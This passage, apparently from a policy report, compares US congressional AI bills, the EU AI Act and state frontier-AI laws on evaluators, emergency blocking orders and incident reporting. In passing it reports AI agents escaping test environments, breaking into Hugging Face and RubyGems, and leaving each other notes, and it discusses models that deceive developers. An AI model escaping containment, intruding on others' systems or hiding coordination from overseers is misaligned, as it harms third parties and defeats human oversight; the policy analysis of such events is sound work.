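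| Payment of evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; common or public funding suggested | The developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State laws on frontier AI | Congress should override them only narrowly, in return for a federal law at least as strong as the Framework | Overrides laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The word "imminent" may be the most important change. Evaluators can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon and whether its safeguards work, but these tests provide little evidence of when anyone will try. A model could be extremely dangerous for a year without any particular attack being imminent. The numerical thresholds come from California law, where they help define the risks that a company must assess and disclose. Using them to decide when the government may intervene makes them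 much more consequential.

The Commerce Department would also have to build its own case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would owe no deference to either. The draft requires the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public (the lost benefit $B$ in the earlier inequality). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model in use ($H$). A judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would be very unlikely to ignore that harm, but the wording would still help the developer's lawyers.

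Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin thinks this could make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated research.

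Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and disputes much of his statement. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the Framework in legislative form, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said the company would rewrite the section on state law and was open to changing the damage thresholds. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and compared the procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety. But he agreed that the standard could not be so high that the government never used the power.

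The workplace comparison supports the case of Anthropic's critics more than Cimino suggested. As Mowshowitz notes, the government can ask a court to stop an imminent danger at work first and hear the employer afterward. Mowshowitz wants the same order for AI, because some of its harms would be irreversible and the evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information inside the company. Anthropic's June Framework already included provisional orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Such orders would protect a company from a long unjustified ban and still let the government act in time.

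By the time the draft leaked, Amodei's views already went beyond it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, hundreds of times the draft's threshold. He also promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of continuous access as employees. Cimino said these ideas were too new for the bill. Amodei still rejects a pause, but in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing the ideas into law, together with a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Evaluators inside the company could watch training as it happened, which the June proposal did not provide for. The speed limit would also go beyond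 aviation regulation, where the regulator judges each design but does not control how quickly manufacturers improve their designs.

### Whether the rules would protect large companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The Decoder reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of this over its support for California's disclosure law and said it was harming startups with exaggerated warnings. Anthropic did have commercial interests to consider in June, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai reads Amodei's essay as partly a message to investors about the advantages of complying early.

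When it endorsed the California law, Anthropic responded to the concern about startups by saying that the law's duties apply to large developers of the most powerful models and that smaller companies are exempt. It also acknowledged that the law would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already do, so complying would cost them little. OpenAI, too, wants rules that do not lock "today's industry structure into law", but Khan finds no mechanism in its plan to ensure this. The plan does not define its threshold or settle who pays, and the required evaluations could impose a cost on startups when they reach the frontier.

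Anthropic's thresholds are specific enough to show roughly how the burden would fall. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. That would give the larger company a real advantage, though the smaller one is already a substantial business. Raising the thresholds would protect more challengers but leave more of the powerful models outside the rules.

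Large companies could gain more from influence over the tests. Khan expects that influence to outlast any influence over the statute, because whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on their measurements. Government needs the companies' expertise, so Khan recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts check them and letting the public body decide the final wording. Khan also questions the need for a private evaluation industry when there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators could examine all of them without being paid by any, but they would have to hire from the same companies and need conflict-of-interest rules.

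The leaked bill makes Sacks's version of the charge harder to believe, because a company trying to shut out competitors with severe rules would not normally propose lenient evaluators and make its own models hard to block. Mowshowitz and Hashim read the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from the government, which fits the text better. Such protection is also a form of capture, and it would benefit Anthropic's large competitors just as much.

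## Bills in the US Congress for testing and approving models

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would regulate frontier AI more strictly than the draft Anthropic had been circulating. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who should do the testing and whether a developer must wait for permission. None is law, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027.

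| | FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
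| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes |

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Seven weeks later, on July 23, they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an approving post on LessWrong, notes that this is fast for Congress. News of the OpenAI escape had just broken, and the Republican cosponsor Erin Houchin cited it in a statement from Trahan's office as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret. Trahan published a revision in November, which Obernolte has not formally joined, though the two are still talking.

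The July bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license "independent verification organisations" to assess the largest developers. The models themselves would not need a licence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a developer's duties would depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years.

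| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year; report risks from internal use |
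| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuous assessment |

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. As algorithms improve, dangerous models could fall below the thresholds.

The reporting rule is stricter than Anthropic's. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, from when it has good reason to believe that the incident happened. Any loss of control counts, even if no one is injured, so the July escape would have qualified if the OpenAI prototype was above the compute threshold.

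The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, requires an evaluator seeking a licence to submit a plan setting out its tests and methods. The Under Secretary must find the plan adequate and the evaluator independent of the AI industry. An evaluator loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it shows that it found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to put their concerns in writing, a reason that Boeing's own certification staff often lacked.

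Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, supports the bill. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he argues that rules fixed in law cannot keep up with AI, while competing evaluators who are accountable for real-world results can. But the bill weakens that accountability by protecting licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Losing its licence would be nearly the only penalty an evaluator faced, and that might happen years after a lenient review.

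Developers would also choose their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI already depend on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select. The July bill is meant to manage this through conflict-of-interest rules and an annual study of the evaluators' independence by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It does not adopt Anthropic's suggestion to assign evaluators at random in high-stakes cases.

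### What an evaluator could make a developer do

At least every six months, the evaluator reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time and lists any corrections the developer should make. The developer has 14 days to describe its response. The evaluator then has a week to judge whether the response is good enough, and the Under Secretary sees that opinion. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether the developer made the corrections.

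The bill does not clearly let anyone order the corrections themselves. It fines a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to respond, but sets no equivalent penalty for responding and rejecting the advice. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears in a list of rules for evaluators' licences and may refer to evaluators' mistakes. The Secretary of Commerce has a firmer power to issue emergency orders, which can suspend a model and describe what the developer could do to end the suspension.

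Evaluators would judge developers against a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, if a model had a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and the model would pass if its expected benefits were worth $11 billion. For airliners, by contrast, the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, regardless of demand for the aircraft. The FRONTIER standard is closer to how an economist would weigh the decision, but it makes it easier for popular models to pass, and developers will find it easier to estimate their sales than the odds of a disaster. Each evaluator also proposes its own method, so two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

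To use the emergency power, the Secretary must meet a separate test by finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", and can then restrict a model's development, internal use or release. The thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage match those in Anthropic's draft, but the July bill defines "imminent" more broadly, as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require an attack to be close. A model that would help a novice build a weapon could qualify even if nobody had yet tried to build one, though a developer would surely argue for a narrower reading.

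Under the June draft, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court after an evaluator found a model too dangerous, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the draft. In July the sponsors instead let the Secretary issue an order first and justify it afterwards, much as Mowshowitz later recommended for Anthropic's bill. They also made these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government used export controls against Anthropic in June because of such a risk, the bill would have required it to use a procedure with deadlines and a right of appeal instead.

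### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is the closest of the three bills to aircraft certification, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. An official who was unsure about a model could withhold approval, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a release go ahead unless an official found a reason to stop it. That difference could decide many cases because current tests are unreliable.

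Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff had criticised that practice. In August, a group of Democratic senators demanded to know how officials judged whether a model threatened national security (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The bill is consistent with that complaint, since a statute can state who decides and on what grounds, and companies can hold officials to it.

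A regulator that must approve every release needs clear standards for approval more than a regulator that intervenes only in emergencies. If Congress created an approval system for AI before anyone had written requirements comparable to the FAA's, officials would have to either refuse everything or rely on their own judgement. Requiring approval could also cause the delays that worried Salvador.

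A requirement that applied only to release would also miss models in internal use, such as the OpenAI prototype that escaped in July. Schiff seemed to recognise this problem in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted them at every company. Monitors with access to unreleased models would cover much of what a release-only requirement misses.

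An earlier bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also made testing a condition of release. Developers would have to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Government teams would attack each model with methods at least as strong as those they expected real attackers to use. The department would give the developer a formal report and use the results to develop standards and licensing procedures.

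A company that stayed out of the programme or broke the ban on deployment would pay at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says this is high enough to stop even the largest companies from treating fines as a business expense. That looks doubtful in 2026, because the minimum comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million a day, which at the maximum rate would be about 7% of the same company's revenue over a year. A wilful violation would also be a crime under that Act.

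### Government evaluators and a speed limit

The SAFE AI Act began as an outline that Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published under that name on November 19. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives their reasons. Jacobs, a California Democrat, objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before a system is widely used. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, asked experts for comments on the outline, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

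Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. They would have no client to please, and they would be more likely than a visiting auditor to hear about something like the notes that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other in May. But the government would have to recruit them from a small pool of specialists whom the companies also want, so the private evaluators in the other two bills have a practical advantage.

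The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. This could spare victims from having to prove exactly what the developer did wrong, which Salvador had expected to be nearly impossible. It would also give companies a financial reason to contain their models even when no regulator was watching. Such liability seems less suited to misuse, where the model does what its user intended, or to a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer.

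The draft's most unusual part would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft therefore combines testing with the power to impose a narrow ban, whereas a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence itself.

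Limits on resources would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips and computing hours, while nobody has an agreed unit for capability. They would also be easier to outgrow. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Salvador's sources estimate, then a company that held its training compute constant for a year would still make as much progress as if it had used

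$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$$

times as much with the old methods. CAISI would need to tighten the limit continually or measure capabilities after all.

Hashim and colleagues object mainly to the timetable. The Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyberattack tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months.

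The July FRONTIER bill has much the same problem. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator within a year of the first suitable one receiving its licence. Even if the Under Secretary granted that licence on the day the rules came out, a developer could go about 18 months without a licensed evaluator. Developers could agree to outside testing sooner, but the law would not require it.

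### The dispute over state laws

All three proposals would let states pass stronger rules of their own. The main federal proposal six months earlier, the June draft of the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on the development of frontier models for three years, including requirements for training, evaluation and release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft aimed to avoid fragmented rules and keep oversight at the federal level. A developer sells the same model in every state, so 50 different testing requirements would be wasteful, and one state could set policy for people who never voted in its elections.

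Critics thought the draft gave too little in return for preempting state laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it overrode state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good. Some conservatives also opposed it. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

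The July FRONTIER bill narrowed the override to three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce their general laws. The sponsors' summary is ambiguous about whether the bill would override existing state laws. It describes the bill as barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations", but names the statutes in California, New York and Illinois as the target. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favours the bill, takes it to apply to new state laws. Companies that wanted to escape the existing laws would have reason to argue that it covers those too.

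Trahan's November revision dropped the override and made federal law a minimum (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). It also added a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves. Obernolte had promoted the July bill partly as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), so dropping the override may help explain why the new version has no Republican sponsor. The issue does not split strictly along party lines, though, since Maloy says she supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

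In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It can adapt to new dangers without new legislation, but a developer may not learn what counted as reasonable until a court rules on an accident. The draft is probably the reported bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought that bill was far from a deal.

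The case for a single national standard is reasonable once that standard is in force, but much weaker during the year or more when a federal office is hiring staff and writing rules. Congress could delay any override of state law until the corresponding federal requirement takes effect, which would eventually give companies uniform rules without leaving a gap.

### A dangerous finding one week before launch

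Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model. A week before the launch, an evaluator finds that the model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen and that its safeguards fail after a few hours of effort. The developer disputes the result and keeps its launch date.

Under the July FRONTIER bill, the evaluator must decide whether the danger is imminent and, if it is, refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, without giving the developer time to fix the problem if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.

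If the evaluator thinks the safeguards are inadequate but does not call the danger imminent, the process is much slower. The evaluator has seven days to file a supplemental report, which could arrive on launch day. The developer then has 21 days to send the Under Secretary its response and the evaluator's opinion of that response. By then the model could have been on sale for three weeks, or be permanently available if the developer had released its weights. The Secretary could intervene earlier without a referral, but the bill does not require the Secretary to act even after receiving one.

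The evaluator might also not have examined the model, because the bill requires continuous assessment of the developer's safety framework and precautions, with reports every six months, but not a separate test of each model before release.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval before the Monday launch. If the application was still open, the regulator could withhold approval until the developer answered the finding or changed the model, and nobody would need to show that an attack was close. If the regulator had approved the model the week before, the government would have to use its power to block it, and the outcome would depend on how quickly officials could act on the new evidence.

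Once the SAFE AI Act was fully in force, government evaluators would probably have found the problem earlier, when they tested the model for internal use. If it appeared only in the final week, they could tell the Commerce Department the same day, and the Secretary could block the launch because the model was unacceptably dangerous. But in the first 18 months, the Secretary would have only the emergency power, which Jacobs describes as meant for a "serious and immediate danger". If the government's own evaluators were not yet in place, the warning would have to come from the company, one of its employees or an outside tester the company had let in.

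## The EU AI Act and US state laws

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, but the European Union and three American states had laws for frontier models. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers AI systems ranging from hiring software to the largest models. The state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, cover only frontier developers and mostly require them to publish safety plans and report accidents. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

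### Bans, high-risk uses and labels

For most AI, a company's duties under the Act depend on what the system is for. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring that leads to unfair treatment. High-risk uses are legal if the provider meets detailed safety requirements. These uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For some other systems, companies have only transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated images. For most remaining uses, they have few duties or none.

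A single article of the Act can combine a ban with a duty to reduce risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act's list of prohibited practices in July. From December 2026, the list will cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. No company may release a system intended for that purpose, whatever evidence it offers. A general image generator is prohibited only if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. For these generators, the prohibition is in effect a duty to reduce risk. Companies may keep developing the underlying ability because the prohibition covers only release and use, so a government would need a broader ban to stop a technology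 from existing.

The high-risk rules are the part of the Act most like aircraft certification. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Sometimes an outside body does the assessment, but a provider can often rely on harmonised standards, the detailed technical specifications that European standards organisations write.

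Those standards were late, so the EU postponed the rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the new dates. Stand-alone systems such as hiring software have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices have until August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, and systems intended for public authorities have until 2030. The two years the EU had allowed were too short to turn its requirements into usable standards for fairly familiar kinds of software. Writing Salvador's certification basis for a frontier model would probably take longer.

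### The rules for general-purpose models

The model behind a chatbot can write poems or malware, so rules based on intended use do not fit it well. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. As a rough guide in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models must, among other things, publish a summary of the training data.

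The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", whose unusual capabilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can change the threshold without a new law when better algorithms or hardware make the old one obsolete. By contrast, only Congress could lower the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act, and a California state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

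*Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act states these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can demonstrate compliance by following it or by another adequate means. The European Commission says most relevant developers have signed.

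OpenAI and Anthropic are among them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that they have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Much as in a safety case, the company first judges what is acceptable, and the regulator can then dispute that judgement.

A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing a systemic-risk model. This gives the regulator earlier warning than most of the American proposals would. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer before training or releasing the model.

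### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

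The Commission can act on its own evaluation, which the agency in Anthropic's Framework might not be allowed to do, but it has to find a problem before it can intervene. According to its *Article 93* page, it can ask for new safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. The Commission describes such talks as its first choice and its formal powers as a fallback. This may get quicker cooperation than a legal fight would, but a model can stay on the market during the talks.

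*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. The FAA has a far larger certification staff and still delegates much of its work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain study that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

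### The investigations and the research exemption

By late September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which MLex described as its first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission's AI Office then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, because it considered the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The first round of requests to leading developers covered, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot escape.

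The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the lab incidents as a test of that question. The Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that this exclusion appears in both the Act's scope and its definition of a general-purpose model. If an unreleased prototype is not legally a general-purpose model, it is hard to see how the duties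 for such models could apply to it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, adds that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product goes on the market.

The Commission says the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The notification rule supports this reading, since a duty to report a model still in development would make little sense if the Act only applied after release. The Act also requires developers to test for systemic risk. If the exemption covers all testing, a developer could have to run a dangerous test but have no duties under the Act if the test went wrong.

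The wording seems to favour the lawyers who doubt the Commission's reading, though the purpose seems to favour the Commission. It may be possible to avoid the question. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran partly on a model called GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the European market, the exemption would be harder to invoke. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests checking whether the companies kept their commitments under the Code of Practice, which would focus more on their conduct than on the status of one prototype.

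Even if the Commission wins the argument, withdrawing a model from the market has no effect if the model was never on the market. Pandit also warns that a developer can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He wants regulators to specify what they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. That would address the cause of the escapes more directly than a recall.

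### Why California's first bill failed

California came close to passing a much stricter law than the one it has now. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely, including copies and modified versions. It would also have placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power. CSIS calls the shutdown requirement one of the bill's most controversial provisions and says it went well beyond anything the EU had considered for the AI Act.

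The AI industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill did not protect against risks from small developers, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). Taken at face value, that objection supported extending the bill to more companies. But Newsom had also publicly worried that too much regulation would hurt the state's competitiveness, and governors elsewhere blocked or delayed AI laws for similar reasons. The expert report he commissioned after the veto emphasised transparency.

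Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. It addressed the objection in the veto message by extending some light duties to smaller frontier developers, which must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. The bill also dropped the shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it, but the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet still lobbied against it. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

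### What the state laws require

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. The law applies its thresholds for catastrophic risk to the harm from a single incident, and Anthropic's draft bill later reused those thresholds. Every three months, these larger companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

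New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and CSIS compare the laws' terms.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, or by designation |
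| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on severity, under the Code of Practice |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required | Not required by the Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
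| Power to take a model off the market | No | No | No | Yes |

Earlier versions of the California and New York bills required audits, but legislators removed the requirement before the final text. Illinois kept the requirement but has no system for licensing auditors.

A state can enforce these laws even though it cannot block a model. In California, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company publishes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The last matters most because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company writes the framework, and a vague one is harder to break. The company can also revise the framework, as Anthropic did with its threshold for biological weapons. A regulator with its own standard could have assessed whether the new threshold was safe enough.

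The state penalties are small for large developers. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be 1,500 times as large. Bad publicity and the threat of an investor lawsuit may well worry a large developer more than the state fine.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Arnold and Llerena, of the legal research group LawAI, concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in under the state laws. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways. Three of the four definitions require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth, which Anthropic's Framework also includes, covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

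Each part of that definition is open to argument, and Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest to establish. The agents did little financial damage and hurt nobody. A state would often need an incident's details to decide whether it met the definition, but the report is supposed to supply those details. Even when a company files a report, it need include little more than the date and a short summary.

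Arnold and Llerena would require reports of any event that reveals unexpected abilities or a security failure, even if it causes no harm. They would let companies file less urgent reports periodically, which should limit the cost. They also want states to be free to share what they learn. Some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal use, so a warning could reach a state agency that has no power to act on it and never reach federal officials.

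The EU's reporting duty appears broader. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the Act covered the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. He notes that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. But OpenAI did not report the earlier escape in May, when its models reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report.

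The missing report could have been the more useful of the two, because if OpenAI had filed it promptly, the AI Office would have known about the problem weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The office could not yet fine anyone or order a change, but it was already holding compliance talks with developers and could have asked OpenAI how it planned to contain its models.

### Evidence from the first months of enforcement

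OpenAI's escapes happened after the EU's duties began to apply but before the Commission could enforce them. They show that a duty to assess and reduce risk did not prevent serious accidents when the regulator could not punish a breach. They are much weaker evidence of how the same duty will work now that a breach could cost more than a billion dollars. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and its only public action toward OpenAI and Anthropic has been to request information.

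The requests may already have given the regulator better information, since the documents the two companies first volunteered were inadequate. Whether better information makes models safer depends on what the AI Office does with it. With 36 people in the evaluation unit and more than 30 companies to question, it could not study many models in depth.

Accident counts will be hard to interpret, too, because an increase in reported incidents next year could mean either that models have become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest. There is also no good comparison group, since the leading developers sell much the same models in Europe, the United States and elsewhere. Most of them had some kind of safety framework before any law required one, so a published framework in California is weak evidence that SB 53 changed the company's behaviour. A fine for breaking that framework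 would not show that the model was dangerous.

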